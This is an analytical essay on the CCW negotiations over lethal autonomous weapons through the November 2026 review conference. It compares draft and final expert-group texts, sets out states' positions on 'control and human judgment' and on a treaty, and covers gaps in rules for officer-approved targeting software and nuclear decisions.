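The CCW is a framework treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. Japan's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the convention has 128 parties, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Many governments want to keep the talks in this forum because the parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

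The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if none of them formally objects. If each of the 128 parties were 99% likely to accept a draft and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28%. Governments follow their allies and trade concessions, which improves the odds, but the chair still has to satisfy the least willing state on every paragraph. The chair usually does this by choosing a vaguer word, dropping a clause or postponing the question.

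In 2023, the parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group could write down what a treaty might contain, but the parties postponed the biggest question, which was whether there would be one.

A government can also let a text pass but record its own interpretation of it. Türkiye did so a few hours before the group adopted its report, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye said that "must" in the text only restates duties each state already has, that the references to control don't require constant direct control, and that the work shouldn't become a step towards a treaty. Brazil supported the same report as a firm foundation for treaty negotiations.

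Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules at the previous review conference, in 2021, and the parties sent the subject back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

### From the December draft to the September report

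The expert group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Its report is dated 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets delegates work past a deadline.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists several drafts between the 18 December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) and the group's final report. The table compares the December draft with what delegates and observers reported about the later versions.

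| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Reported changes up to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks | The chair recorded that only capability counts, not intended purpose |
| Chain of command | A responsible human chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethics | Still in the text in the final session, but the reference to ethics was gone by the end |
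| Scale and duration | Limits on target types, time, area and number of engagements, and use against military objects only | "Military objects only" gone by July; number of engagements missing from the text in the last week |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, a mechanism such as self-destruction, or both | No delegate listed it among the losses |
| Automation bias | Measures to prevent and reduce it "as much as possible" | Still in the text in the final session; afterwards Norway mentioned only "bias mitigation" |

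The definition may be the group's most useful result. Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that could choose among tanks by itself is exempt from senior review if the Pentagon intends operators to pick each tank. The chair interprets the group's definition as classing the same drone as autonomous because it is able to choose by itself. He added that the group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

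Ireland and Colombia treat the chair's reading as part of the outcome, but it is a statement for the record, and the definition is only a "working characterization" that states may revise. A government that wants to exempt its own drones could still reopen the question.

The limits on scale matter most for weapons that nobody can call back. The December draft named the main quantities that determine how many civilians such a weapon might hit by mistake, but it set no figures for them. The ICRC made this point in the final week, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. Without figures, a state could comply by limiting a drone to either one square kilometre or a hundred.

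The restriction to military objects would have been stricter. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restore it as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. That would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which software might attack after the soldiers have got off. It would also have excluded the petrol station that the Russian drone targeted in Zaporizhzhia, because a petrol station is not military by nature.

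The December draft lets a state choose how to provide for deactivation, so a drone with a reliable self-destruct timer would comply even if its operator had no way to stop it. A proposal in the final week, apparently from Ireland, would have gone further by requiring that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that air defences may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The operator of a drone that searches an area for 20 minutes has far more time.

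Delegates also disagreed about whether states would have to take all these measures. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make safeguards optional. Canada thought the measures should depend on context and didn't regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

### What Human Rights Watch says was cut

Human Rights Watch says the final report removes references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also says the report narrows the text's scope from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL). It blames these changes on "certain states, including Russia and the United States".

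The December draft supports part of this list. It required states to take its rules into account in "design, development, and use" and to give ethical considerations due regard. Panama, Ireland and Cuba said afterwards that the ethical language was no longer there.

The words "reliability", "predictability", "explainability" and "traceability" do not appear in the December draft, which called only for users to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. A delegate in an undated United Nations transcript welcomed the "introduction" of predictability, explainability and traceability, and by July all four words were in paragraph 39(c), according to the ICRC. Brazil was therefore mistaken when it said that wording on reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version. Negotiators added the four words in 2026 and removed them the same year, so a comparison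 of only the December and September texts would not show the removal.

Human Rights Watch slightly overstates the change in scope. In the chair's account, control and judgment must ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". This wording is narrower than the December phrase, "international law, in particular IHL", but it could include more than IHL. Britain argued that similar wording from the United States would cover all the relevant obligations. Israel wanted to mention only IHL.

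The list also leaves out some important losses. The December draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Brazil said the final report fell short of recognising that prohibition, and the ICRC said a ban on unpredictable weapons had not survived. France and Norway regretted losing the rule that a weapon may not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, which would most obviously apply to a drone that keeps learning in flight. France and Ireland also regretted losing legal reviews for modified systems.

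It is harder to establish who demanded each cut. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but didn't name the delegations. Canada backed the narrower American wording on the scope of the law and Britain found it acceptable, so that wording had more support than Human Rights Watch implies. The delegates' public statements don't individually link each of the other cuts to Washington or Moscow.

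### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel, Russia and the United States had opposed that term in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia said it was subjective and had no general relation to international law. The United States said it was new and not required by international humanitarian law.

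The final report uses "control and human judgment". Israel said the reverse order, "human judgment and control", could be read as one concept and suggest that a person has to keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise their judgment earlier, when they design the system, plan the mission or activate the weapon.

Britain made a related argument, that control by a person is only one kind of control. A boundary programmed into a drone's software also controls the drone. On that view, humans must still judge whether a particular attack would be lawful with those controls in place. Portugal disagreed and said that control must be inherently human.

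The ICRC took a position between them, saying the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack but does not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon itself. A commander who limits a drone to a small area and a short time, and knows that only military vehicles are there, could meet this requirement even while doing other work, but not by sending the same drone into a town without knowing who is there. According to Italy, the final report accepts human control exercised "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh had warned that such wording should not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

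### Two more years

The expert group recommended that the review conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

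NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

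The new mandate is a modest step forward because the experts, who previously had to list what an instrument might contain, now have to write one. But the instrument could be a political declaration, and a single party can block a recommendation to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

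The conference also failed to review how states were implementing the existing convention, which Nakamitsu attributed to procedural disagreements.

### The dispute over a treaty

Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons. It considers existing law fully applicable and expects these weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control. Such a rule would be nearly useless in a dispute, because a state accused of losing control of its weapon could decide for itself what control means.

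The US delegation asked for more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons. It suggested several years of talks with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. RTS reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement in November. In 2021 the United States had preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour.

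The American request for technical work has some merit. The group didn't agree on when a state should review a modified weapon, and a badly drafted answer could block routine software updates or let dangerous ones through. But the technical work doesn't have to delay negotiations. Norway pointed out that CCW members held expert meetings alongside their negotiations on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s. Those negotiations produced a protocol in 2003.

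China's short statement supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and called for a mandate that everyone could accept. It didn't say whether the rules should be binding. With that position, China can support almost any outcome and avoid blame for blocking one while Russia and the United States object openly.

Among the seven, Austria argued that without common rules, states would develop a "myriad" of national approaches that would undermine the law. It also doubted that more discussion would resolve any issues left over from the group's last week. New Zealand said a binding instrument would set common standards and improve compliance. Brazil thought the CCW was the best place to agree on such an instrument, but not if that meant postponing it indefinitely.

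The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. In its working paper, it gives several reasons for banning those that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might also adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might get them too. These arguments are all weaker for a weapon that attacks only radars, so the ICRC would restrict such weapons rather than ban them.

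In September, the ICRC's delegate stressed that the time for discussion was over. After the November conference, the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). With Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, it called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the three groups argue that states need to act before armed forces come to depend on these weapons, and say some states have been "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

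Support for negotiations has grown. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties in favour in August, and Human Rights Watch reported 70 in September, about 55% of the membership. If the CCW decided by majority vote, negotiations could already have begun.

Singapore gave the best argument for patience. It said many would see a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which willing states negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did and gave up a weapon that had killed many civilians. The mine ban is also a warning, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it for fear of a Russian attack.

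Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than limits on mines. An inspector can count the mines in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an army can change that software overnight. A treaty that relied only on outside inspection would therefore be weak. A treaty could also require states to keep flight recordings and test results for investigators to examine after an attack, which would help even if inspections before a war were impossible.

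Panama mentioned another route, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. This would start negotiations without everyone's approval, though the parties would probably still expect to adopt the result by consensus.

### Attacks that an officer approves

The talks leave out most situations in which a commander is under pressure from a superior, a long queue of targets or a high confidence score. If software recommends a target and an officer approves it, the system does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, however little the officer checked the recommendation.

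A protocol based on this text would therefore not cover the strike on the lorry in the farmyard or the attacks in Gaza in which officers reportedly took 20 seconds to approve a name. It probably would not cover the attack on the school in Minab either, since the public accounts describe people reviewing and approving the target. IHL applies to all these attacks, but no international text sets out how the software, the screen and the reviewer should work together.

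The December draft asks states to reduce automation bias among people who use autonomous weapons. People who supervise an air-defence battery or decide whether to launch a drone certainly need such measures, but the clause wouldn't apply to the software used by an officer who approves 1,000 machine-generated targets a day. This exclusion is odd, because that officer has far more opportunities to trust a wrong label.

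The chair's capability test might bring a few of these systems back under the definition of an autonomous weapon. Suppose an army connects its targeting software to missile launchers, and the software could order an attack by itself, but a setting makes it wait for an officer's approval. The combined system can act without the officer, so on the chair's reading it would count as an autonomous weapon. It would not count if engineers made it technically impossible to attack without approval. The test therefore gives armies a reason to build in an approval step that the software can't bypass, but no reason to ensure that the officer has the time and information to use it.

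Governments have some reason to keep the talks narrow. Decision-support software includes maps, weather forecasts and fuel calculations, and a treaty that covered all of it would be unworkable. States took more than a decade to agree on a provisional definition of a much smaller category. They could instead start with software that recommends targets, and require an independent source for each target and a record of what the approving officer saw. Many armed forces claim to do something similar already, so they should find these rules easier to accept than a ban on a weapon they want.

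### General Assembly votes and voluntary commitments

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few opponents can't block its resolutions, but the resolutions don't bind states. In December 2024, it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with 166 countries in favor, 15 abstaining, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A year later, in resolution 80/57, the Assembly asked CCW members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument.

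That is more than twice the 76 states that Human Rights Watch had counted as supporters of negotiations a month earlier. Part of the difference may be that voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. But the Assembly can also start treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so the worry Singapore raised about the CCW would also apply to talks started by the Assembly.

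The United States has promoted a voluntary alternative, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Fifty-four states, but not Russia or China, had endorsed it by the time of *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper written to support Canada's leadership of a working group on accountability.

The declaration is weaker than a treaty but broader than the CCW text, because it covers military AI in general, including software that only advises. It calls on states to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, so that they understand the software's limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The farmyard officer's training would have fallen short because it left out the software's known errors. But the declaration has no inspectors or penalties, and a state can endorse it without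 publishing anything about its training.

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The REAIM summits cover other military uses of AI as well as weapons. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China declined. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, and the United States and China did not. This record suggests that the largest military powers have difficulty accepting even voluntary texts, which are easier to adopt than treaties.

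### Nuclear weapons

States' clearest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul blueprint contains similar language. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join the 2022 statement or the one by Biden and Xi.

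The US draft of the Political Declaration included a nuclear commitment, but the version that other states endorsed later in 2023 omitted it, so the declaration doesn't address the most dangerous possible use of military AI.

The promise by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could keep it even if software analysed the satellite data, concluded that missiles were on their way and sent the warning straight to a president with a few minutes to respond. The 2022 promise also covers actions that inform the decision, so it seems to require a person to assess the warning first, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Neither promise specifies how much time that person must have, or whether they need a second source, such as Petrov's radar operators.
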